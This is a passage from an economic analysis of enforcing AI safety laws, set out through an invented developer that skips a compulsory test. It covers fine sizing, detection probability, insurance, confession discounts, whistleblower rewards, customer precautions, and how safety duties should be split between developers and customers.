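A parent company could also put a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. An enforcer can hold the parent liable or require the subsidiary to set money aside before launch.

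### What insurance does to the threat

If an insurer pays the fine and charges every developer the same premium, skipping the test costs the developer nothing extra. But if the insurer acts as another inspector, checking whether the developer ran the test and charging more if it didn't, the developer again has a financial reason to run it. In the invented example, the surcharge would have to be about $300 million, the average cost of a $2 billion fine when the chance of detection is 15%.

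Many legal systems forbid insurance against fines but allow it for ordinary damages. Shavell points out that companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, since much of the payout would cover losses that their victims would otherwise bear. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem, but it improves safety only if insurers can observe a company's precautions and set premiums accordingly, and insurers have little experience with rare accidents caused by AI models.

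### Why courts may cut large penalties

Large penalties tend to lead to long appeals. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court reduced the award to about $500 million. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for breaking competition law. A European court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision two years later.

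A developer that expects a judge to halve its fine will treat a $2 billion fine as $1 billion. Heavy fines can also make a sanction less likely, as Becker warned. Suppose the legislature doubles the fine in the invented example to $4 billion, and judges respond by demanding such strong proof that only a quarter of findings, instead of half, lead to a sanction. The detection probability then falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and the average penalty stays at $300 million. An enforcer can reduce this problem by showing the court how it calculated the fine. A judge may find $2 billion easier to accept if internal documents show a $300 million gain and past cases show how rarely such violations are detected.

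### Keeping something in reserve for worse violations

If the fine for a small violation is already the maximum, a large violation brings no extra fine to discourage it. George Stigler made this point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). Economists call the discouragement of worse offences marginal deterrence.

Suppose the invented developer has three compulsory tests to run. Skipping one gains $300 million, and skipping all three gains $700 million. If the fine is $2 billion and the probability of detection is 0.15 in both cases, the expected fine is $300 million. On average, the developer then gains nothing by skipping one test but gains $400 million by skipping all three. The fine for skipping all three would have to be about $4.7 billion to deter the developer from doing so. In practice, skipping three tests is probably easier to detect than skipping one, which would reduce the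 difference between the fines needed.

Concealment needs its own penalty for the same reason. A developer that already faces the maximum has an incentive to delete its logs if doing so lowers the chance of being caught. Current state maximums leave little room for such distinctions. New York's attorney general must fit the penalty for every first violation, from a late document to a deliberate breach of a safety framework, between zero and $1 million.

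### Fixed, daily and turnover-based fines

A fixed maximum penalty is easy to understand and hard to dispute in court. But it doesn't vary with what the developer gains from the violation, so a legislature has to guess how much a developer will gain by skipping a test several years from now. Daily fines grow with the length of the violation, which gives a developer a reason to fix it once an investigation starts. They suit a missing safeguard better than a single false statement, which is hard to measure in days.

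Fines based on turnover grow with the industry, but a company's turnover is a poor guide to how much it gains from skipping a test. If a company with revenue of $200 billion, most of it from advertising, skipped the same test for the same $300 million, the European maximum would be $6 billion instead of $600 million, which would be enough to deter it at a detection probability of 0.05. The smaller company might gain more from skipping the test because it depends entirely on AI, but its maximum fine is lower.

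Basing the fine on the gain avoids this. US federal criminal law already allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. In the invented example that is $600 million, the same as the European maximum, so it too deters only when the detection probability is at least one half. At a detection probability of 0.15, the fine would need to be about 6.7 times the gain. The enforcer would still have to prove the gain, including the uncertain value of a lead. A workable rule might set the fine at a multiple of the proven gain or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher.

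### Taking the model off the market

An order to stop selling a model costs the developer its profit for as long as the order lasts. In the invented example, a ban that lasts until the developer has run the missing test would cancel out the eight weeks of early sales. A sanction that only takes back the profit isn't enough to deter, so with a detection probability of 0.15, the ban would have to last about 53 weeks (eight weeks divided by 0.15). This calculation counts only sales, but the enforcer can do it without knowing how much the developer earns per day.

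An order that covers only part of the market has to last longer. If the enforcer's territory accounted for a quarter of the developer's sales, the ban would need to last about four years. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York's attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. StateScoop reports that a state office could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research. A limit on computing could hurt a leading developer more than a local sales ban, because it would slow development of the next model.

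US Senate negotiators have discussed giving the courts a role when the government wants to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a narrower version promoted by Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a release risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This power is meant to prevent catastrophes and would be of little use as a penalty for skipping a test, because the government would have to prove the danger that the test was meant to measure.

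A ban also harms customers. If a hospital network has built its records system around the model, a year without it could do more harm than the violation. A developer with many such customers may doubt that the enforcer would impose the ban. Suspending new sales while existing customers keep their access is a milder penalty but a more believable threat.

### Making executives personally liable

The person who decides to launch may gain only a tiny fraction of what the company gains. Suppose an executive in the invented example would earn an extra $2 million from meeting the launch date. At a detection probability of 0.15, a personal loss of about $13.3 million would cancel the executive's expected gain, while the company would have to lose $2 billion to cancel its own. Personal liability is therefore most useful against a developer that can't pay a large enough fine.

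The RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the developer's filings, according to PYMNTS. American chief executives and finance chiefs already certify their company's financial reports under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. Certification makes it easier to establish who is responsible when a launch passes through several committees. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a prison term of the same length for developing superintelligence, but that would punish people for building a type of system, however thoroughly they had tested it.

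Executives who face personal fines will look for protection, and their company can promise to cover the fines or pay them more for taking the risk. The law therefore has to forbid reimbursement or use prison, which a company can't reimburse. Personal liability may also make managers avoid learning about violations. An officer who would be punished for knowingly skipping a test has a reason to discourage written warnings, and without those warnings the violation would be harder to prove against the company too.

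### Damages, including for harm too large to compensate

Victims' lawsuits could supply part of F without a regulator acting. The New York, California and Illinois laws don't allow private suits over violations of their safety requirements, though New York's preserves whatever rights people have under other laws. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes draft House legislation from October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senators have also discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

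Damages alone are a weak deterrent in the invented example, because skipping the test raises the chance of a serious accident by only two percentage points. Even if every victim sued and won, damages would have to reach $15 billion per accident to offset the $300 million gain. If only half of them won, damages would have to reach $30 billion, equal to a year and a half of revenue.

The largest harms would never lead to a payment, either because the developer couldn't afford it or because no courts would be left to order it. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could plausibly have become much worse. These damages would reflect the "uninsurable" risk the developer took, whether or not it acted maliciously. Weil would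 combine them with strict liability and compulsory insurance for dangerous systems.

Suppose that skipping the test in the invented example also creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. On average, that is $100 million of harm for which the developer would never have to pay. Skipping the test makes smaller, related accidents, for which the developer could pay, two percentage points more likely. If a court added $5 billion in punitive damages for each of these accidents, the developer would bear the missing $100 million on average. If only half of the accidents led to a judgment, the court would have to add $10 billion to each judgment.

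The advantage of this method is that it works before a catastrophe, using cases that courts can hear. But the amount depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the addition would be $50 million instead of $5 billion. Current American law is also an obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, so an accident that did $10 million of harm could rarely support a punitive award above $90 million. The Court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil accepts that legislation may be necessary. The method also requires a harmful accident before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe came first, or if the only earlier failures hurt nobody, courts would have no case in which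 to award the damages.

### Paying people who expose violations

A fine can also make detection more likely if the enforcer shares it with whoever exposed the violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth over $1 million. At 10%, an engineer who reported the skipped test in the invented example would receive $200 million from a $2 billion fine, but only $100,000 from a $1 million fine. The smaller award may be less than a year's salary and is poor compensation for ending a career in a small industry. Low fines therefore weaken deterrence both directly and by giving witnesses less reason to report violations.

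If rewards doubled the number of employee tips, the necessary penalty in the invented example would fall to about $1.4 billion, as calculated earlier. The enforcer would pay the informant only after collecting the fine, so the scheme wouldn't need a large budget. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested going much further, with "fine-insured bounties". Everyone would have to carry insurance that guaranteed payment of any fine, and whoever proved a violation would collect it. That would address both the difficulty of detection and violators' inability to pay, but it would leave enforcement to people who search only for violations that are profitable to prove.

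Large rewards have side effects even in the modest version. An employee might keep quiet while a violation grows, because a larger fine brings a larger reward. Others will submit weak claims in the hope of a payout, and investigators will have to spend time on them. Reducing the reward for late reports would help with the delay, and requiring informants to supply documents that the enforcer can check would discourage weak claims.

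### Why it can pay to reward confession

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the case for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If a violator can confess and pay a fixed amount equal to, or slightly below, the penalty it would otherwise expect on average, it will confess. Deterrence hardly changes because violating costs about as much as before. The enforcer no longer has to investigate that violator, and the violator faces a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

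If the full penalty in the invented example is $2.4 billion, a developer that skips the test and stays silent loses an average of $360 million. Reducing the penalty to $330 million for developers that confess makes confessing better than staying silent for a developer that has already skipped the test. A developer that is still deciding does better by running the test, because $330 million is more than the $300 million it would gain by skipping it. The violation is therefore unprofitable even with an 86% discount for confessing, though a discount that large may look scandalous in a newspaper.

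Compliance rises if the enforcer uses the time it saves to audit developers that haven't confessed. If that raised the detection probability from 0.15 to 0.20, staying silent would cost a developer $480 million on average, and the enforcer could raise the penalty for confessing to $450 million. Some developers that confess will have made an unusually large gain, and others will have discovered a mistake after launch. Confessing early also gives the second group a chance to run the missing test or withdraw the model before anyone is hurt.

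The arrangement fails if the discount for confessing is too large. If confessing cost only $100 million, the developer could skip the test, confess on launch day and keep $200 million. To guard against this, the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy lets the agency waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, but reserves its right to take back what they gained from the violations.

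A discount for confessing can't make up for weak detection either. In the invented example, the detection probability for internal use is 0.025, so a developer that stayed silent would pay only $60 million on average, even with the full penalty at $2.4 billion. It would confess only if the discounted penalty were below that, and the violation would then remain very profitable. Evidence from the American programme fits this reasoning. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them.

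Confession may have consequences that the enforcer doesn't control. A developer that confesses in New York could be providing evidence to California, the European Commission and any customer that wants to sue. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which reduces this risk for incidents. But with a maximum fine of $1 million and a detection probability of 0.15, a discount could save a first-time violator at most $150,000 on average. Few developers would risk publicity about an untested model to save that much. Confession would be more likely if the fine were larger, if enforcers agreed to honour each other's discounts, and if the discount were smaller once an investigation had begun.

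### Whether certainty matters more than severity

Certainty and severity are interchangeable in the deterrence condition, but research on crime suggests that people don't respond to them equally. Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Much of the evidence on severity concerns prison sentences. Under California's three-strikes law, a third conviction could bring 25 years to life. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in a study that Nagin discusses, estimated that this threat reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%, a modest effect for such a large increase in sentence length. Lee and McCrary found that when young people in Florida turned 18 and faced adult courts with much longer sentences, their offending fell by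 only about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change.

Some of the evidence that certain punishment deters comes from Hawaii's HOPE programme, which gave people on probation frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail for every failed test. In a randomized trial, 21% of participants were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. But a later trial with about 1,500 people in four other states found no overall reduction in arrests. Certainty has the better record, but its effect depends on how well a programme works in practice.

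Companies have lawyers and finance departments, so they may respond to the severity of a penalty more than teenagers do. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that among American pulp and paper mills, one additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Mills that hadn't been fined responded almost as strongly as the one that had. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

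The spread to other mills suggests that a fine changed what those mills believed about the regulator. American mills measure their own discharges and report them regularly to the regulator, so it often already knew about a violation, but the mills didn't know whether it would act. Of the three factors, the fine raised their estimate of the chance that a finding leads to a sanction. Regulators didn't impose fines at random, so part of the fall may reflect whatever led them to start imposing them.

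This gives an AI enforcer reason to punish the first clear violation it finds promptly and publicly, even if the fine is modest. Leading developers watch each other closely, so they would probably notice the penalty. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An early case could add more to the unit's credibility than the announcement did.

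However, an enforcer shouldn't expect AI developers' violations to fall by two thirds. The mills were numerous, had clear numerical limits and made the same choice every month for a fairly small saving. There are only a few leading AI developers, their rules are vaguer, they don't send the regulator a monthly record showing whether they complied, and one early launch might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sally Simpson and colleagues' (2014) systematic review of research on corporate crime didn't find that legal penalties consistently deter companies, and found better results for approaches that combine several measures. No comparable study of AI developers exists, partly because the laws are new.

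## What customers can do to protect themselves

An enforcer can fine a developer only after finding a violation. Customers can act sooner, because they decide whether to buy a model and what to let it do. Economists use the term "self-protection" for spending that lowers the chance of harm. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from self-insurance, which reduces the loss if harm occurs. Ordinary insurance pays for some of the loss.

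| Measure | Main cost | What it does for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | Staff time and a later start | Screens out models that often fail at the customer's own tasks |
| Limiting access | The model does less useful work | Contains the damage from a fault or an attack |
| Monitoring in use | Reviewers and stored records | Stops a fault from continuing unnoticed |
| Keeping a second supplier | A second contract and set-up | Allows a quick switch away from a faulty model |
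| Contract terms | Bargaining, and perhaps a higher price | Bring earlier warning of incidents and some repayment |
| Delaying adoption | Benefits lost while waiting | Lets other users find the faults first |
| Insurance | The premium | Pays for some harm after it happens |

### How the measures work

Testing a model before buying it protects customers mainly from faults that are common in their own line of work. A travel agency, for example, could try out a chatbot on 300 typical questions. If the model gives bad advice in 1% of its answers, this test has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The chance falls to 3% if the model gives bad advice once in 10,000 answers, yet an agency that answers a million questions a year would still give bad advice to about 100 travellers.

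Limiting the chatbot's access reduces the damage from faults that testing misses. The agency could let it read booking terms but not passport details, and have an employee approve each refund, though this would slow service. Monitoring catches some of the remaining faults. An employee who read 200 conversations a week would have an 87% chance of seeing a one-in-100 fault in the first week, but would probably miss the one-in-10,000 fault for months.

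A contract can give the customer the right to audit the developer's test records and require the developer to report incidents within a set number of days. It can also include an indemnity, a promise to repay certain losses. An indemnity reduces G because it makes an accident cost the developer more. In the invented example, skipping the test makes a serious accident two percentage points more likely. If the developer had promised its customers another $1 billion per accident, G would fall by $20 million, to $280 million. A national bank may be able to negotiate such terms, especially if it can credibly threaten to switch to a second supplier. A small travel agency will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

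Customers can discourage unsafe deployment by waiting for the result of the compulsory test before they buy, because launching early then gains the developer nothing from them. Waiting a fixed time after launch still rewards an early launch. If a hospital always waits three months, a developer that launches eight weeks early also gets the hospital's order eight weeks early.

The same distinction applies to the other measures. A customer that restricts every model equally protects itself, but it buys less from careful and careless developers alike, so it may hardly change G. To reduce G, customers have to treat tested models better than untested ones.

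### How many firms take precautions

Many firms seem to give AI systems too much access. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. Only 22% applied their access controls consistently, and 79% reported that agents created routes into their systems that were hard to monitor.

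Choi also cites IBM's 2025 finding that 97% of organizations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls. This is weak evidence that controls help, because it leaves out organizations that had no incident, and they may have lacked proper controls just as often. It is hard to find reliable counts of how many firms test models before purchase, keep a second supplier, negotiate audit rights or buy insurance for AI.

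Choi's own model shows why access limits matter to a firm deciding how much AI to use. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ) × α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how well the firm has prepared for it, and d is spending on security. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λ determines how much damage a breach does. The damage also grows with capability, because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access. If the firm chooses its security spending to maximize profit, its best level of deployment is

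α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

as long as λθ is at least 1. The table applies this formula to a firm with μ = 5. The values are illustrative.

| AI capability, θ | Best deployment with weak access limits (λ = 4) | Best deployment with tight access limits (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

With weak limits, the firm should use less AI after the first improvement, because the risk grows faster than the benefit. With tight limits, it should use more AI after every improvement. Choi stresses that capability and access don't have to rise together, and that the paradox disappears if firms give each system only the access its task requires.

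A customer that can contain a faulty model is more willing to buy it, so better access limits could increase the developer's sales and therefore its gain from launching early. The developer might also do less safety work if it expects customers to contain the faults. An enforcer therefore shouldn't assume that every customer precaution reduces G.

### When insurance weakens precaution

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker worked out in 1972 how insurance changes the incentive to avoid harm. Suppose a customer has income I and faces an accident that would cost it L. It spends e on precautions, which reduce the accident's probability, q(e). Healthcare Economist, a blog, reproduces their result that the benefit of slightly more precaution is

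−q′(e) × [U(I − e) − U(I − L − e)],

where U is the satisfaction that money brings. The first factor is how much an extra dollar reduces the probability of an accident. The second is how much worse off the accident would leave the customer. An uninsured customer should keep spending until this benefit no longer exceeds the satisfaction it gives up by spending another dollar.

Insurance can both weaken and strengthen a customer's incentive to take precautions. It reduces the customer's loss from an accident, so the customer gains less by avoiding one. But if the insurer charges careful customers less, precautions also lower the premium.

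Suppose a customer faces a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 million. A $100,000 test would lower the chance to 3%. Without insurance, the test saves the customer an average of $200,000, so it is worth running. If the customer has full insurance at a fixed premium, the test saves it nothing. But if the insurer can verify the test and lowers the premium from $500,000 to $300,000 in return, the test is worth running.

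Insurance can lead a cautious company to take more precautions than it would without cover. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls it surprising that insurance and self-protection could be complements. One reason is that precautions can fail. An uninsured customer that pays for the test and has the accident anyway loses $10.1 million instead of $10 million, and a company close to bankruptcy may fear that outcome more than it values the lower odds of an accident. An insured customer that pays for the test gets the lower premium whether or not the accident happens. But self-insurance measures, which shrink the loss, do much the same job as an insurance payment, so customers with more of one want less of the other. A backup system is an example.

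Harm that can spread between companies further weakens their incentive to take precautions. If a compromised AI agent at one company can infect its suppliers' systems, the suppliers get some of the benefit of preventing the compromise. *Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies* shows that people in this position invest too little in protection when they can't coordinate. Insurance deductibles, which make the policyholder pay part of each loss, partly correct this.

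### What insurers now cover

Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced an optional exclusion for commercial general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

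The exclusion is broad. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", which would include a travel agency's chatbot. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, reports that Berkley, an insurer, has introduced its own "absolute" AI exclusion. Other policies may still cover some losses. For example, if an AI failure shut down a logistics platform and interrupted a customer's business, the customer's cyber or property insurance might pay.

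It isn't yet clear how many customers have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were filing more AI exclusions, and quoted a specialist who expected some version to spread quickly to most lines of insurance. A filing shows only that an insurer may want to use an exclusion. Insurance News, an Australian trade publication, quotes a lawyer who expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers apply these exclusions.

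When insurers exclude AI losses from general policies, customers bear more of the cost themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. But an exclusion treats customers that test their models the same as those that don't, and it does little to deter customers that couldn't pay their victims anyway. Insurance priced according to customers' precautions would do better on both counts. Fenwick compares AI to cyber risk, which general policies covered by default until insurers excluded it and began selling separate cyber cover. If AI follows the same path, insurers could ask for a developer's test results before covering its customers. One large insurer asking for those results would probably have more influence than thousands of small firms asking separately.

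### Precautions that protect other people

The best-known evidence that private precautions can deter crime in general comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the car is stolen, police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it. The arrest rate was three times as high with the device, and in Los Angeles LoJack led police to break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars.

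Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack, a hidden car transmitter, became available, while other crimes hardly changed. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so every car became riskier to steal. In central cities, every three devices prevented about one theft a year. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after LoJack arrived, although other causes may have contributed.

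Ayres and Levitt estimated that, in high-crime areas, an additional LoJack brought society benefits worth 15 times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought one. Some insurers offered discounts, but these were far too small to make up the difference.

Visible precautions can push crime towards other people. In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in certain states and advertised which ones had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) found in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* that thieves stole fewer of the protected cars and more unprotected ones in neighbouring states. This working paper suggested that most of the prevented thefts had moved, but the published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, gives a lower estimate. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, and 18% of that reduction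 moved to unprotected cars of the same models in states without LoJack.

### How far the comparison with car theft holds

Displacement is a realistic worry when criminals use AI systems to attack companies, because hackers may avoid a bank that visibly monitors its AI agents and attack one that doesn't. A developer deciding whether to skip a test usually can't single out careless customers in this way, because all its customers use the same model.

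A developer may get around customers' demands for safety evidence by offering a thoroughly tested version to banks and an untested one to small firms, or by launching first in countries where buyers ask fewer questions. An enforcer should therefore check whether customers that ask for less evidence receive a less safe product.

A few vigilant customers could protect many others. According to Gonzalez-Navarro, only 1.5% to 2% of cars had LoJack in the American study. Suppose a model has 1,000 customers and 20 of them (2%) monitor it well. If each of the 20 has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them notices it.

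A customer that notices a fault protects others only by reporting it. The owner of a stolen car calls the police to get it back, but a customer that finds a fault can switch off the affected feature and may stay silent to avoid bad publicity or a dispute with its supplier. The incentive problem that Ayres and Levitt found is also likely to arise here. A customer that receives only a tenth of the benefit from a check will pay for it only if the total benefit is at least ten times the cost. Giving customers a share of any fine that results from their reports would narrow the gap between their own benefit and the total.

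It is also harder for customers to keep their testing secret, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and may be able to see which customers test it heavily. Customers can at least store their own records of the model's answers without revealing how closely they read them.

### Customers who check the regulator

Customers who can't judge a model may still be able to judge whoever oversees it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups whose members tend to copy choices that have worked well for others like them. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. A regulator receives funding only when users adopt AI.

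In the basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing, because enforcement costs them money and brings in no extra funding. Even a severe penalty for unsafe developers therefore has no effect. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still worth having and otherwise adopt nothing.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps in some cases. But, as in the inspection game, enforcement can lapse once there is nobody left to catch, allowing unsafe development to return.

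Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI if that record is bad. A regulator that stops enforcing now loses its funding. In the main example, funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so when developers are safe, an enforcing regulator earns 3.5 and a lax one earns nothing. Developers comply because the penalty for unsafe development is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5. With these values, safe development can last.

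If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding it protects, the arrangement fails. Selective users, finding no regulator that has earned their trust, can then make themselves worse off by turning down unsafe AI that would still have been worth having. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), keeps the conclusion that discerning users support safe development only if regulation isn't too expensive.

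In the model, everyone who adopts AI checks the regulator's record first, which is a generous assumption about users. If only a share k of users check and the rest adopt regardless, a regulator that stops enforcing loses 4 × k. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcing is still worthwhile if more than one user in eight checks. If the cost rises to 2, at least half of users have to check.

Real regulators also don't usually lose funding when customers delay buying AI systems. The mechanism fits private auditors better, because they depend on fees. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to publish summaries of their audits. If major customers announced that they would disregard audits from firms with a record of missing violations, a lenient auditor would be worth less to the developers that hire it. Customers could do this only if someone published a record of what each auditor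 missed. Alalawi and colleagues recommend registering models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system, and having evaluators publish their testing plans in advance.

### The effect on the necessary penalty

In the invented example, the developer gains $340 million from early sales and from customers who stay because its model arrived first. If buyers responsible for about 30% of that sum refuse to buy until they see the test result, G falls from $300 million to about $200 million.

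Suppose also that customers' monitoring creates an independent 10% chance of a sanction. The developer escapes a sanction only if neither the regulator's own work nor the customers' reports lead to one. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.765, so p, the chance of a sanction, rises from 0.15 to 0.235.

| Customers' behaviour (invented example) | G | p | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
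| No extra caution | $300 million | 0.15 | $2.0 billion |
| Cautious buying only | $200 million | 0.15 | $1.33 billion |
| Monitoring only | $300 million | 0.235 | $1.28 billion |
| Both | $200 million | 0.235 | $851 million |

Together, the two changes reduce the necessary penalty by more than half, to $851 million. Even with customers' caution, that is more than the $600 million that European law would allow against this developer, and the American maximums are far lower.

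The gain from monitoring depends on customers finding violations that the regulator would miss. If they report only what audits would have found, the probability of detection, p, stays at 0.15 and the penalty has to be $1.33 billion. Customers may well notice different faults from auditors, but a faulty answer doesn't prove that the developer skipped a test. The 10% figure for customer detection is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero for some violations.

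Customers may also spend less on protecting themselves when the regulator does more, as Becker expected. If the regulator raised its chance of reaching a sanction from 15% to 20% and customers let theirs fall from 10% to 5%, the combined probability would rise only from 23.5% to 24%. Developers would face almost the same threat as before, but the regulator would pay for a larger share of the enforcement.

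### What customers can't see and don't pay for

Customers' choices reward safety only if their information is good enough. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model users who rely on news coverage to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. If every user follows reports that are right with probability q, a safe developer sells to a share q of them and an unsafe one to the remaining 1 − q. When adoption by all users is worth b and safety costs c, safety pays only if

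(2q − 1) × b > c.

If b is 10 and c is 4, the reports have to be right more than 70% of the time. Reports that are right half the time are no better than a coin toss, so they give developers no reason to be safe.

Good information costs money and becomes less useful as more developers act safely. Once every developer is safe, a user who pays for reports learns nothing useful and occasionally rejects a safe product because a report is wrong. Users then have a reason to stop paying, and if they do, developers can neglect safety again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that cooperation breaks down if either reliable reporting or safety is too expensive.

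Customers know most about faults that appear often in their own work. They seldom know whether a model could help an outsider plan a cyberattack, or whether the developer's staff use an untested version internally. Seeing the developer's test results helps customers judge the cyberattack risk if they can understand them. It does little about internal use, because customers can't refuse to buy a model that isn't for sale.

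Customers also have little financial reason to prevent harm to third parties. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, warns of trouble when the people who guard a system aren't the people who suffer if it fails. Suppose a company uses an AI model to screen job applicants. Checking the model would cost $100,000, save the company $50,000 in poor hiring decisions, and spare wrongly rejected applicants $1 million in lost earnings. The check is worthwhile for society, but the company would lose $50,000 by running it.

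Customers' caution therefore lowers the necessary penalty mainly when the missing test covers harm to the customers themselves. If the test covered unfair rejections of job applicants, G and p would barely change, and the penalty would have to stay close to $2 billion.

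## Dividing safety duties between developer and customer

Customers' caution can lower the penalty needed to deter a developer, but it can also give the developer a reason to do less safety work. In the invented example, the developer's gain from skipping the test, G, is $300 million after subtracting an expected accident loss of $60 million. Suppose a law makes customers check every model before they use it, which prevents half of those accidents. The expected loss falls to $30 million, so G rises to $330 million. With a detection probability of 0.15, the smallest penalty that deters the developer rises from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, unless the checks also expose more violations.

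A legislature deciding whom to regulate therefore has to consider how a duty on one party will change what the other does. Two recent economic models of this effect give different results on whether a weak rule for customers can make AI products less safe.

### How a weak rule for customers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one developer and one customer that adapts the developer's model for a particular market. A version of the paper appeared in the journal PNAS in July 2026. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the customer or both. The developer then brings the model up to a safety level s₀. The customer raises it to a final level s₁, or walks away, in which case neither earns anything. Safer products bring in more revenue, r × s₁, of which the developer receives a share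 δ. In the simplest version, where safety is all that matters, the profits are

developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

customer: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)².

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. The paper's worked case sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. If the parties also split revenue equally and there is no rule, the customer receives 0.5 in revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Its profit is highest when it adds 0.25, whatever level the developer has reached. The developer faces the same calculation and also contributes 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50 and each party makes a profit of about 0.188.

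Suppose the law requires the customer to bring the product's safety to at least 0.40, below the 0.50 the parties already achieve. If the developer does nothing, the customer starts from zero. It would choose to stop at 0.25, but the law makes it continue to 0.40. That costs the customer 0.16 and leaves it a profit of 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The developer collects half the revenue, 0.20, and has no costs. This is more than the 0.188 it earned before, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

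The table shows what the formulas give for this and other rules.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Customer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Customer must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.10, customer 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.110 |
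| Developer must reach 0.50, customer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

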